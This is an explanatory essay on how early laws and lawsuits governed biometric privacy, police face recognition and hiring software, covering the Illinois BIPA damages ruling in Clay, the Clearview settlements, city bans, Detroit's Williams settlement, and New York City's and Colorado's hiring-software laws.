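On April 1, 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the Seventh Circuit reversed three of those rulings. When an Illinois statute doesn't specify when it applies, courts apply procedural changes to pending cases as well as future ones, but substantive changes only to the future. Illinois courts treat a change in remedies as procedural. The judges noted that the legislature had amended the section on damages but not the section on companies' duties, and that plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular sum because damages were discretionary.

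The workers replied that *Cothron* had made each scan a violation, so the amendment wiped out thousands of violations that had already happened. The court answered that *Cothron* was about when a claim arises, not what counts as a violation when a judge sets damages. This distinction is a little strained, because the amendment's wording, that a company "has committed a single violation," seems to describe how many wrongs occurred and not just the damages for each. But the practical result matches what the legislature evidently wanted and what the Illinois Supreme Court had invited it to consider.

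The ruling does not settle the question, because retroactivity is a matter of Illinois law, and a federal court can only predict how the state's highest court would rule. No Illinois appellate court had addressed it when the law firm Thompson Coburn analysed the decision in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The Illinois Supreme Court could have the final say in a later case, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*.

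Thompson Coburn notes that lower damages may also affect whether a case qualifies for federal court. An individual claim for $5,000 falls far short of the $75,000 required for most suits between citizens of different states. A class suit generally needs more than $5 million at stake, or more than 1,000 people at $5,000 each. Smaller cases may therefore go to state courts, where *Clay* is persuasive but not binding.

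### Employers and privacy advocates on the damages clause

Employers mainly complain that the clause made settlements depend on fear. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, which represents defendants, writes that plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of ruinous damages to inflate their demands, especially as trial or class certification approached. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief in *Clay* asking the court to limit recovery in pending cases. By July, experts expected the decision to lower settlement values, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

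Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported Rosenbach in 2019, think the act works because its damages are sizeable. Complying costs little, but most violations go unnoticed, so a company that expected to pay only for proven losses would have little reason to comply. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *Rosenbach*, and Hartzog makes a similar case for letting individuals enforce privacy law.

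Advocates are right to support fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per person, which roughly make up for the many victims who never sue. But employers are right that these damages should not be multiplied by the number of scans, since a worker who scans 1,500 times is no less likely to find a lawyer than one who scans once.

The cap weakens the incentive to correct a violation. A company that has already scanned its workers without consent now owes them nothing more if it continues for another five years, so it may be tempted to leave the system alone until someone sues. But new employees would still add to what it owes, and a judge could still issue an injunction, so the loss of deterrence is probably modest.

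Large verdicts remain possible under the per-person rule. In 2022, in the first jury trial under the act, a Chicago jury found that another railway company, BNSF, had violated the rights of 45,600 truck drivers. The judge awarded $5,000 per driver, or $228 million, but later ordered a new trial on damages because they were discretionary. The parties then settled for $75 million.

Suits have also continued since *Clay*. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge certified a class of workers against Universal Intermodal, a defendant in one of the three cases the Seventh Circuit had just decided. Sidley reports that plaintiffs still frequently file new claims.

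### What the act changed

The act's best-known result is Facebook's $650 million settlement over a feature that suggested names for the people in users' photographs. The judge who approved the deal in 2021 expected everyone who filed a claim to receive at least $345. Later that year, Facebook announced that it would shut down its face-recognition system. TikTok settled for $92 million and Snap for $35 million.

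Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, recovered almost as much per resident as private lawyers did in Illinois. Its $1.4 billion settlement with Meta comes to about $45 per resident, compared with about $50 from the Facebook settlement in Illinois. But Texas sued after Facebook had settled in Illinois and announced the shutdown, when the facts and the legal risk were already clear, and the money went to the state. Texas has since obtained a billion-dollar settlement from Google that also raised biometric issues, according to a headline cited in Cybersecurity Law Report's *BIPA Litigation Dynamics Following Seventh Circuit Clay Decision*. The Illinois litigation probably made the Texas cases easier to bring.

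Settlement totals are a poor measure of ordinary compliance. More than a thousand suits imply that many employers ignored a simple rule for years, but the suits also gave other employers a strong reason to start using consent forms. Some companies withheld products instead. In 2018 Google did not offer people in Illinois or Texas a feature that matched selfies with museum portraits, and Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognises faces, in Illinois. The Google example suggests that the Texas statute affected behaviour even before anyone had enforced it. It also suggests that advance rules can keep products off the market without any lawsuit, because a company that could ask for consent may decide that the risk of a mistake is too great.

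### Clearview and the people without a statute

The lawsuits against Clearview AI are the clearest test of what the act added to existing law. The company computes a vector for each face in its database of copied photographs. After the New York Times described its business in January 2020, people across the country sued, and a federal court in Chicago handled the class actions together.

The plaintiffs' claims depended on where they lived. Illinois residents sued under the biometric act. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied on statutes not written with biometric data in mind, such as those on the commercial use of a person's identity. Everyone else had only a claim of unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should give up gains it made unfairly. Hamilton (2026), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Clearview AI*, called that claim speculative. The objectors could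 not identify any biometric class action in which a court had entered judgment on such a claim and ordered the company to stop.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had sued Clearview separately under the Illinois act, won the most important restriction. A 2022 settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complied with the act, and required an opt-out program for Illinois residents. Clearview's customers had included private businesses, but since the settlement, at the latest, it has served only government agencies and their contractors. The state statute therefore ended a line of business nationwide.

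The class action had a harder time because Clearview had little money. A mediator attested that it could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. At $1,000 each, a million Illinois residents would be owed $1 billion, while the company was valued at about $225 million. Clearview fits the case in Shavell's model where a firm has too few assets for the threat of damages to deter it.

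The lawyers therefore negotiated an unusual deal that would give the class the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million on that valuation, if the company went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court approved the settlement. Illinois residents in the class would each get ten shares of the proceeds, residents of California, New York or Virginia would each get five, and everyone else would get one. The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business.

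Critics found it strange that the deal compensated people for an invasion of privacy by giving them a stake in its success. A bipartisan group of states complained that it included no injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). Public Citizen, the consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal required victims to endorse the activity they were suing over. None of the eight original class representatives had agreed to the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others.

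The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit set the approval aside on July 13, 2026. The problem was that every representative came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would receive a single share. Hamilton did not object to the stake or the missing injunction. The case went back to the trial court, and the class has no approved settlement.

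The parties negotiated the ten-to-one split without a ruling on what the claims were worth, but the judges agreed that the Illinois claims were probably the strongest and the nationwide ones the weakest. People whose legislatures had waited relied on general law, which gave them very little to bargain with. Clearview has also extended its opt-out program to other states, or stopped doing business there, when a new biometric law required it. Hamilton wrote that a court could ask only whether the settlement was fair, and that weighing solved crimes against surveillance was a job for the political branches.

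The Illinois act offers much less protection against Clearview's remaining customers. In 2008, legislators removed public agencies from the bill and exempted the contractors of state and local government, so the statute that drove Clearview out of the private market does not require police departments to get consent.

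## Did banning police face recognition first work?

Illinois left police out of its biometric act, so limits on police face recognition had to come from elsewhere. San Francisco banned it in May 2019, before the public knew of any American arrested because of a false match. Such bans kept departments from running their own searches, but officers sometimes asked neighbouring departments to run searches for them. Two of the best-known bans lasted less than two years. The most detailed American limits came later, from a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Detroit. They bind one police department, and a court can enforce them only until 2028.

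### Unlocking a phone and searching a database

The term "face recognition" covers two tasks. Verification compares a face with one stored template to check that someone is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a picture of an unknown person with every face in a database and lists the most similar ones. Police use identification when they have a security camera image of someone but no name.

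Identification is much more prone to false matches because it involves so many comparisons. Suppose the software matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A stranger who picks up a phone will almost never unlock it, but a search of 10 million photographs should produce about ten false matches. If the person in the picture is not in the database, every match is false. The consequences of errors also differ, since a phone's owner can type a passcode after a failed match, while a person whom police falsely match may go to jail.

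San Francisco's ordinance defined face recognition as a process that helps identify *or verify* a person by their face.

### San Francisco's ban and the city's phones

The Board of Supervisors passed the ordinance on May 14, 2019, making San Francisco the first US city to stop its own departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Litigation still had some influence. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traced the city's review of surveillance to the false arrest of Denise Green, a driver whom police stopped after a licence-plate reader misread her plate. Her lawsuit reached a federal appeals court in 2014, five years before the ban.

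The police had little face recognition to dismantle under the ban. They had begun a 90-day trial of software for searching mugshots that January and turned the software off when the trial ended, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019). They took down the servers once the ban took effect.

City staff then discovered that the ordinance had outlawed many of their own phones. Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019) quotes an aide to Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ordinance, as saying that iPhones with Face ID were illegal even with the feature turned off. The board amended the law in December. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco tweaks facial recognition ban*, departments may now buy such a device if they can show that nothing else meets their needs, but employees have to turn off the feature and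 use a passcode. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, adopted similar exemptions.

This mistake did little harm. It inconvenienced the government that had made it, nobody had a financial interest in keeping it, and the board corrected it in about seven months. Restricting the ban to identification would have avoided the problem, but it would also have let police check a detained person's face against a licence photograph. The board kept the broad definition and made an exception for phones.

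### Virginia's ban, repeal and ban

Virginia went further in 2021 by barring every local and campus police department from buying or using face recognition unless a later statute expressly authorised it. The ban did not cover the state police. In March 2022, eight months after it took effect, lawmakers voted to lift it. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that some said they had always meant it as a pause while they evaluated the technology. Senator Scott Surovell, who sponsored the repeal, argued that the technology would help police solve and prosecute crimes more efficiently. Another supporter said officers already looked through hundreds of photographs and the software would only do this faster.

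Opponents cited higher error rates for people of color and the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. The ACLU of Virginia and its allies opposed any police use, arguing in *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022) that police use such tools disproportionately in Black and Brown communities, whatever the vendors' test results.

The replacement, which took effect in July 2022, let police search for suspects, victims, witnesses and missing people but barred them from tracking anyone in public in real time. It made misuse a crime, but it also had two weaknesses.

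The law required software to achieve at least 98% "true positives" in federal accuracy tests, with little variation between demographic groups. That figure measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. The law set no limit on false matches for people who are not in the database, and those errors can put innocent people in jail.

The other weakness concerns warrants. Police could not use a match in a sworn statement to establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds they need for an arrest warrant. Surovell expected this to force them to find corroborating evidence. But a detective could put the matched person's photograph in a lineup and, if a witness chose it, tell the judge about the witness without mentioning the match.

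Virginia provides little evidence either way. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it, either directly or through another agency. Of the other three, two had withheld their reports because of ongoing investigations and one did not know it had to report. Departments that had never considered using the technology most often cited lack of money, and only a handful cited the state's rules. Legislators had asked for recommendations based on two years of data, but the report made none because there was no data.

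The 2022 law expired on July 1, 2026. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary of new laws for police and prosecutors, lists the expiry and no replacement. According to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, the 2021 ban, which the legislature had repealed, is back in force for campus police. The same two acts governed local police, so the ban has presumably returned for them too. The state police, whom the ban never covered, seem to be no longer bound by the 2022 restrictions, though they stopped using their face recognition software in March 2024.

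A temporary law is supposed to help legislators learn before they decide again. Virginia's expiry date forced legislators to make that decision, but they had no new evidence because few police departments wanted the technology enough to pay for it.

### New Orleans and the politics of crime

New Orleans banned police face recognition in late 2020 and partly reversed the ban in July 2022 by a council vote of 4 to 2. Insurance Journal (2022) linked the reversal to killings reaching levels last seen in the mid-2000s, and noted that crime had been low when the council passed the ban. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called the reversal a stride towards public safety. The ACLU of Louisiana said there was no evidence it would reduce violence. The new ordinance required police to get a judge's approval and limited searches to investigations of 39 types of violent crime, according to Insurance Journal's *New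 Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022).

Police did not keep to these strict conditions. Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former officer, had installed more than 200 face-recognition cameras around the city and was sending officers live alerts when someone on a list walked past. The Electronic Privacy Information Center calls this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance, which allowed only searches in specific cases. The council then considered authorising live recognition.

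Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed such reversals to increased lobbying by developers as well as to crime. The Security Industry Association's *U.S. States and Cities Rethinking Bans, Setting Rules for Law Enforcement Use* (2022), from a trade group whose members sell the technology, argued that sweeping bans have unanticipated consequences. It cited Portland, Oregon, where the mayor was asking the public and other agencies to help identify people four months after the city's ban took effect. This is a fair criticism, but it shows only that a ban has drawbacks. Legislators would also need to know how many crimes police would have solved with the software, and Virginia's experience suggests that many departments manage without it.

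### Searches by other departments

A city's ban applies only to its own employees, and its police exchange information with other agencies every day. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records showing that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had asked other agencies to run face recognition searches for them.

| | San Francisco | Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Ban passed | 2019 | 2020 |
| Known outside searches | At least 5 | At least 13 |
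| Result | No matches | Apparent matches in some cases |

Biometric Update reported that San Francisco's requests went to the police in nearby Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre. The Austin figures come from the Post's article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Police Found Ways to Use Facial Recognition Tech*.

These numbers are very small for large police forces over several years, so the bans probably prevented most of the searches that officers would otherwise have made. But the records may be incomplete. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, described officers sending other departments a "be on the lookout" flyer with a suspect's photograph (Kennedy, 2024). A department that receives the flyer can run the photograph through its software and reply with a name, and the first department can deny having asked for a search.

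San Francisco's drafters had foreseen some of this, since their ordinance covers information obtained from face recognition as well as the software itself. Other laws were looser. Virginia's ban says a department may not "purchase or deploy" the technology, which does not clearly cover asking someone else to use it. The Markup (2021), a news outlet, examined 17 bans and found police who believed they could still use the technology.

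San Francisco voters have since loosened the city's controls by passing Proposition E in March 2024. It lets police use more surveillance technology without the supervisors' prior approval, and Kennedy counts face recognition among the tools it covers.

### What the Williams settlement requires

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for 30 hours. Face recognition software had wrongly matched a still from a watch shop's security camera to his driver's licence photograph. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States based on such a match. In April 2021, with the ACLU's help, he sued the city, its police chief and the detective on the case. He alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate who issued the warrant, and that Detroit had neither a policy on face recognition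 nor proper training.

The parties settled in June 2024. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 without admitting liability and agreed to enforce two police directives that together regulate each stage of an investigation. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) reproduces both directives.

An officer may request a search only for a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion, so a shoplifting case like the one against Williams would not qualify. The search must use a still image, not live or recorded video. Officers may not use the software on mobile devices or to check anyone's immigration status. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on any match before the investigator receives it, and the investigator may use it only as a lead.

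Before an investigator may hold a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that independent, reliable evidence points to the suspect. The lineup may not contain the image the search produced. The officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect, must show them one at a time, and may not tell the witness that police used face recognition.

Police need more evidence than a match and a lineup identification to make an arrest. Two commanding officers also have to approve. A warrant request must include the report on the match, which lists flaws in the original picture, any edits to it, and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds.

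The settlement also required an audit of cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face recognition match led to an arrest or a warrant. If police found no independent evidence, they had to notify the prosecutor. ACLU lawyer Phil Mayor told Insurance Journal (2024) that people who have both a match and a lineup identification against them are often under heavy pressure to plead guilty.

The lineup rules are the settlement's most valuable part. Software picks people because they resemble the culprit, so a witness who sees one of them beside five random fillers is quite likely to choose the lookalike. The witness then seems to confirm the match independently but is repeating the software's mistake. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a rigged lineup and says it lies behind every known wrongful arrest of this type in Detroit. Virginia's 2022 law did not address this problem.

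The settlement is much weaker on enforcement. Only Williams and the defendants can ask the court to enforce it, so anyone else arrested in breach of its rules could not. The court's power to enforce it ends on June 28, 2028. Until then, the city has promised not to weaken the protections it added after Williams sued, but after that Detroit's police commissioners could approve a looser policy.

### Why other suits left no rule

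Police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, over a carjacking in Detroit. Face recognition software had matched video from a gas station to a file photograph of her, and the victim picked her out of a photo lineup. She sued that August, and within days the police chief announced limits on using its matches in lineups.

The city left Woodruff's own case by agreement in November 2024. In August 2025, Judge Judith Levy granted summary judgment to the detective, the only remaining defendant. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reported that Levy found the arrest troubling but noted that the detective had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. The city had offered to settle earlier. Woodruff's lawyer said she would appeal.

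The Woodruff ruling is one of the few on the merits in a face-recognition arrest case, and legislators should learn more from it than from a settlement. Detroit's rules now forbid arrests based only on a match and a lineup identification, yet Woodruff could not hold a detective liable for an arrest based largely on those two things. If the ruling stands, a legislature that wants police elsewhere to meet Detroit's standard will have to write it into law.

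Suing the city instead of the officer is also difficult, because the plaintiff must show that a city policy or custom, or sometimes a failure to train officers, caused the violation. Detroit raised this defence against Michael Oliver, another man its police had wrongly arrested through the same kind of mistake. It then settled *Oliver v. City of Detroit* in August 2024 for $110,000, according to Kamani (2026). The settlement added no limits on police.

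### The suits of 2026

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests involving police use of face recognition. The real number is probably higher, because suspects may never learn that police used it. That month, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) announced a suit by Robert Dillon. He alleges that police used a false match to get a warrant for a crime in a city he had never visited, and that they concealed evidence that would have cleared him.

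In September, TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reported a $10 million suit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective. US marshals had arrested the plaintiff, a Tennessee woman named Lipps, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that a suit in Reno, Nevada, may depend on how well the city trained its officers and also raises questions about police relying on matches from private security systems.

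Police arrested and jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. On November 6, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective over a face recognition match. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. He also rejected, for now, the detective's claim of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

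The Kentucky and Detroit rulings are compatible because Osorio alleges that the detective had only the match, while Woodruff's detective also had the victim's identification. They suggest that existing law may stop police from relying on a match alone, but not from putting the matched person in a lineup and treating the victim's identification as independent evidence. However, both rulings come from trial courts, and the Kentucky ruling takes Osorio's allegations as true.

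The Florence Police Department, where the detective works, already had a policy that a match was only a lead. If Osorio's account is right, the policy did not protect him. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of matches in arrest warrants, which would give such a policy the force of law.

### A British court and an American agency

Courts can also make governments write rules without dictating their content. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police*, the campaigner Ed Bridges challenged cameras that scanned passers-by in Cardiff and compared their faces with a list of wanted people. Police had not stopped or arrested him. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the force had violated his right to privacy because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. It also found that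 the force had not properly assessed the privacy risks or taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

But the court didn't ban live face recognition. It held that the force's use would have been proportionate if the legal framework had been adequate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was slight. The force rewrote its policy and later resumed using the technology. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance in 2022. But in December 2025, more than five years after the judgment, the Home Office was still consulting on what a dedicated legal framework should contain. By then, the government had paid for more vans with live recognition cameras.

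The judges in *Bridges* identified a specific defect, and their ruling, unlike Detroit's settlement, covered every force in England and Wales. But police could satisfy the court by writing a more precise policy, and once they had, Parliament was under less pressure to decide how much scanning to allow.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, made a rule through a case against one company. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Rite Aid disputed the charges but accepted an order that banned it from using face recognition for security in its stores for five years. The order also required it to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms it developed from them. If Rite Aid later used another biometric security system, it would have to test the system for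 errors and bias, tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them based on a match, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks.

Like RealPage's decree, the Rite Aid order is detailed enough for a legislature to copy but binds only one company. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban now restrains almost nobody. Private face recognition still affects policing, as the Reno suit and Project NOLA show.

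### Bans or settlement rules?

| Rule | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban | City departments | Until supervisors or voters change it | Police can ask other agencies to search |
| Virginia's 2022 law | State, local and campus police | Expired in July 2026 | Lineups could hide a match from the judge |
| Detroit's settlement | Detroit police | Court enforcement ends in June 2028 | Only the parties can enforce it |
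| *Bridges* | Police forces in England and Wales | Until Parliament or a higher court changes it | Police can comply by writing a narrower policy |
| FTC order | Rite Aid | Five-year ban, to December 2028 | The company has closed its stores |

Bans protect everyone in a city from the moment they take effect, including people who could never find a lawyer, while a suit protects only those in the defendant's jurisdiction. Williams waited more than four years from arrest to settlement. But bans also stop searches that would have found the right person, as police supporters in Virginia argued. Detroit's directives still allow searches for serious violent crimes and home invasions, but police lose possible leads in lesser cases such as shoplifting.

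Neither approach reliably lasts. Voters who have just seen a surge in killings can undo a ban, as New Orleans did within two years. They can't lobby a judge as easily, so Detroit's rules are safer until 2028 but less safe afterwards.

Detroit's directives guard against evasion better than a ban does. They specify which outside database police may search and require a supervisor to approve the request. They also let other agencies request searches only for crimes that Detroit itself could investigate this way, which keeps police elsewhere from using Detroit to get around their own city's ban. These controls work because police can search openly and leave a record, whereas an officer who wants a search in a city with a ban has a strong incentive to avoid leaving one.

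Civil-liberties groups can still argue that wrongful-arrest suits address only mistakes. A camera network that correctly recognised everyone at a protest would produce no wrongful arrests, so no suit like Williams's would follow. The ACLU's Virginia affiliate opposed all police use, while its Michigan affiliate, representing a man the software had misidentified, accepted a settlement that lets police use matches as leads, followed by what Mayor called "old-fashioned police work."

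Live surveillance and searches of a single photograph therefore call for different timing. The case for acting first is strongest for live surveillance, because American lawsuits rarely test it and cities will find the cameras hard to remove once installed. For photograph searches in criminal investigations, waiting produced a workable account of how a false match leads to an arrest, which the early bans lacked. A state could now enact Detroit's rules on lineups and warrants and let people sue if police arrest them in violation of those rules.

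## How did early laws on hiring software fare?

A job applicant whom software ranks too low usually gets a rejection and may never learn that the employer used software, whereas someone police arrest over a false match knows that something went wrong. Lawmakers who regulated hiring software therefore concentrated on making employers test it and tell people about it. New York City has enforced such a law since July 2023, but its rules let many employers conclude that the law does not cover them. Colorado passed a much broader act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before any employer had to comply.

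### How New York City narrowed its law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in December 2021. The law regulates automated employment decision tools, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes as computational processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their discretionary decisions. An employer that uses such a tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also notify candidates, list the characteristics the tool assesses, and explain how to request another selection process. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

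The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assist" more narrowly than most people would. CIO Dive reports that the department proposed its first rules in September 2022, revised them that December, and changed them again after a second public hearing. Under the final rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from human judgment or other factors. A score that counts for a third of a hiring decision can therefore fall outside the law if another criterion counts for more.

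If an employer marks applicants out of 100, with 40 points from software, 40 from an interview and 20 from references, the law does not apply, because the software carries no more weight than the interview. If the employer moves one point from the interview to the software, the law applies. An applicant could lose the job over a poor software score under either scheme.

Software that rejects applicants before anyone interviews them is harder to exempt, since the employer relies on nothing else at that stage. But an employer can say that a recruiter reads each résumé alongside the score and makes an independent judgment. Outsiders cannot see how much the score influenced the recruiter, and the employer decides for itself whether to order an audit. DLA Piper calls the question of whether a tool is exempt "highly fact-specific" and recommends consulting a lawyer.

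Employers also have a reason to decide that the law does not cover them. An audit costs money, and a bad result posted on the employer's website would help rejected applicants sue under ordinary discrimination law. Unless the law also leaves companies little choice about whether to test, a duty to publish results adds to the reluctance to investigate that van der Merwe and colleagues warned about.

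### What a bias audit measures

The audit is a simple calculation. If the software accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the software advances. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For example, if the software advances 240 of 600 men and 120 of 400 women, the selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. If the software gives scores instead, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

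Federal agencies traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effect on a protected group and doesn't require proof of intent. Local Law 144, the city's audit law, sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example could post its 0.75 and keep using the software without violating that law, though it might be violating older ones.

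The audits also measure only unequal effects by race and gender, which is why *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how the law worked in practice, calls them disparate impact studies. An auditor could meet every city requirement without checking for the age bias that applicants allege in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Even for race and sex, the ratio can mislead if the auditor combines different jobs. Suppose a company's software advances 60% of applicants for warehouse jobs and 20% of applicants for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 500 men and 100 women apply to the warehouse, and 100 men and 500 women apply to the office, the software advances 320 of 600 men and 160 of 600 women. The combined impact ratio is 0.5, although neither job shows any disparity. Combining jobs can also hide a real disparity. A low ratio is therefore a reason to investigate, but a high ratio is only weak evidence that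 no disparity exists.

### What the state's auditors found

Few employers published audit results at first. In September 2023, about two months after enforcement began, Matt Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that tips from lawyers and auditors and his publication's own searches had turned up results from only five companies. Such a search will miss some, and many employers may have correctly concluded that the law did not apply to them, but five is very few for a city the size of New York.

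The most serious evidence came from a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, which covered the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed the bias audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, DLA Piper reports. Some of the 17 may not be violations, and one company may account for several of them. But even if only half were violations, the department would have missed most of them. The Comptroller also found that city staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which has the expertise they lacked.

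The department also waited for complaints instead of looking for violations, and it received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to 311, the city's hotline, operators failed to route 75% of them to the department. Better routing would help only a little, because applicants who have received no notice seldom know they have anything to complain about. An advance rule is supposed to work even when victims do not notice their injury, and the city gave up much of that advantage by relying on complaints.

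DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* predicts stronger enforcement because the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The most promising change is the plan to interview employers and, where appropriate, ask them to demonstrate their software. Reviewing posted audits cannot identify employers that wrongly decided they were exempt, but a demonstration could show how much weight recruiters give the score.

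The city council has since ordered a study, but it will not fill the gap either. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to examine how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees and "the administration of their municipal duties." The study therefore covers city employees and applicants for city jobs, not private employers. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

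Illinois instead amended its general civil-rights statute. Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice about their use of AI and has forbidden them to use it in a discriminatory way in employment decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The ban regulates the result of the decision, whereas New York City regulates a test. An employer in Illinois cannot avoid the ban by giving the software 40 points instead of 41, since older civil-rights law would forbid a discriminatory decision anyway. Disputes over coverage will continue, because the notice duty depends on what counts as using AI. The ban's strength will also depend on the evidence applicants can get, because employers must now tell them that they used AI, but applicants still have to show that it discriminated.

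### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado tried to make companies prevent discrimination before it happened. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. Jones Day's *Colorado Enacts AI Consumer Protection Legislation* describes it as the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, meaning systems involved in "consequential" decisions such as hiring. The law required the developers who make these systems and the deployers who use them to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination."

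The act, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), defined that term as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of characteristics such as age, race or disability. To meet the duty, an employer needed a risk-management program. According to HR Dive, the employer also had to assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of any modification, notify the people affected, and publish a statement about the systems it used.

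The word "unlawful" tied the duty to existing civil-rights law, so employers would have had to predict, for each product, which disparities a court would find unlawful. In Kaplow's terms, the duty was a standard, which courts would have had to define case by case. Only the attorney general could have brought those cases, so rulings would probably have been rare.

Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect in February 2026, according to The National Law Review. They had more than 20 months but could not agree on amendments, so they just postponed the act to June 30, 2026. In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up proposed a new framework. StateScoop (2026) reported in late April that nobody had introduced a bill based on it, though the session was due to end in mid-May.

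### xAI's suit and the federal government

By then the act was in court. On April 9, 2026, xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the Grok language model, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop him from enforcing it. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company argued that the act compelled speech and favoured some viewpoints over others, regulated businesses outside Colorado, contained key provisions that were too vague, and denied equal protection. The equal-protection claim rested partly on the act's exemption for discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

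The US Department of Justice joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law on April 24. It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Proskauer links the intervention to Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump challenged state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do so.

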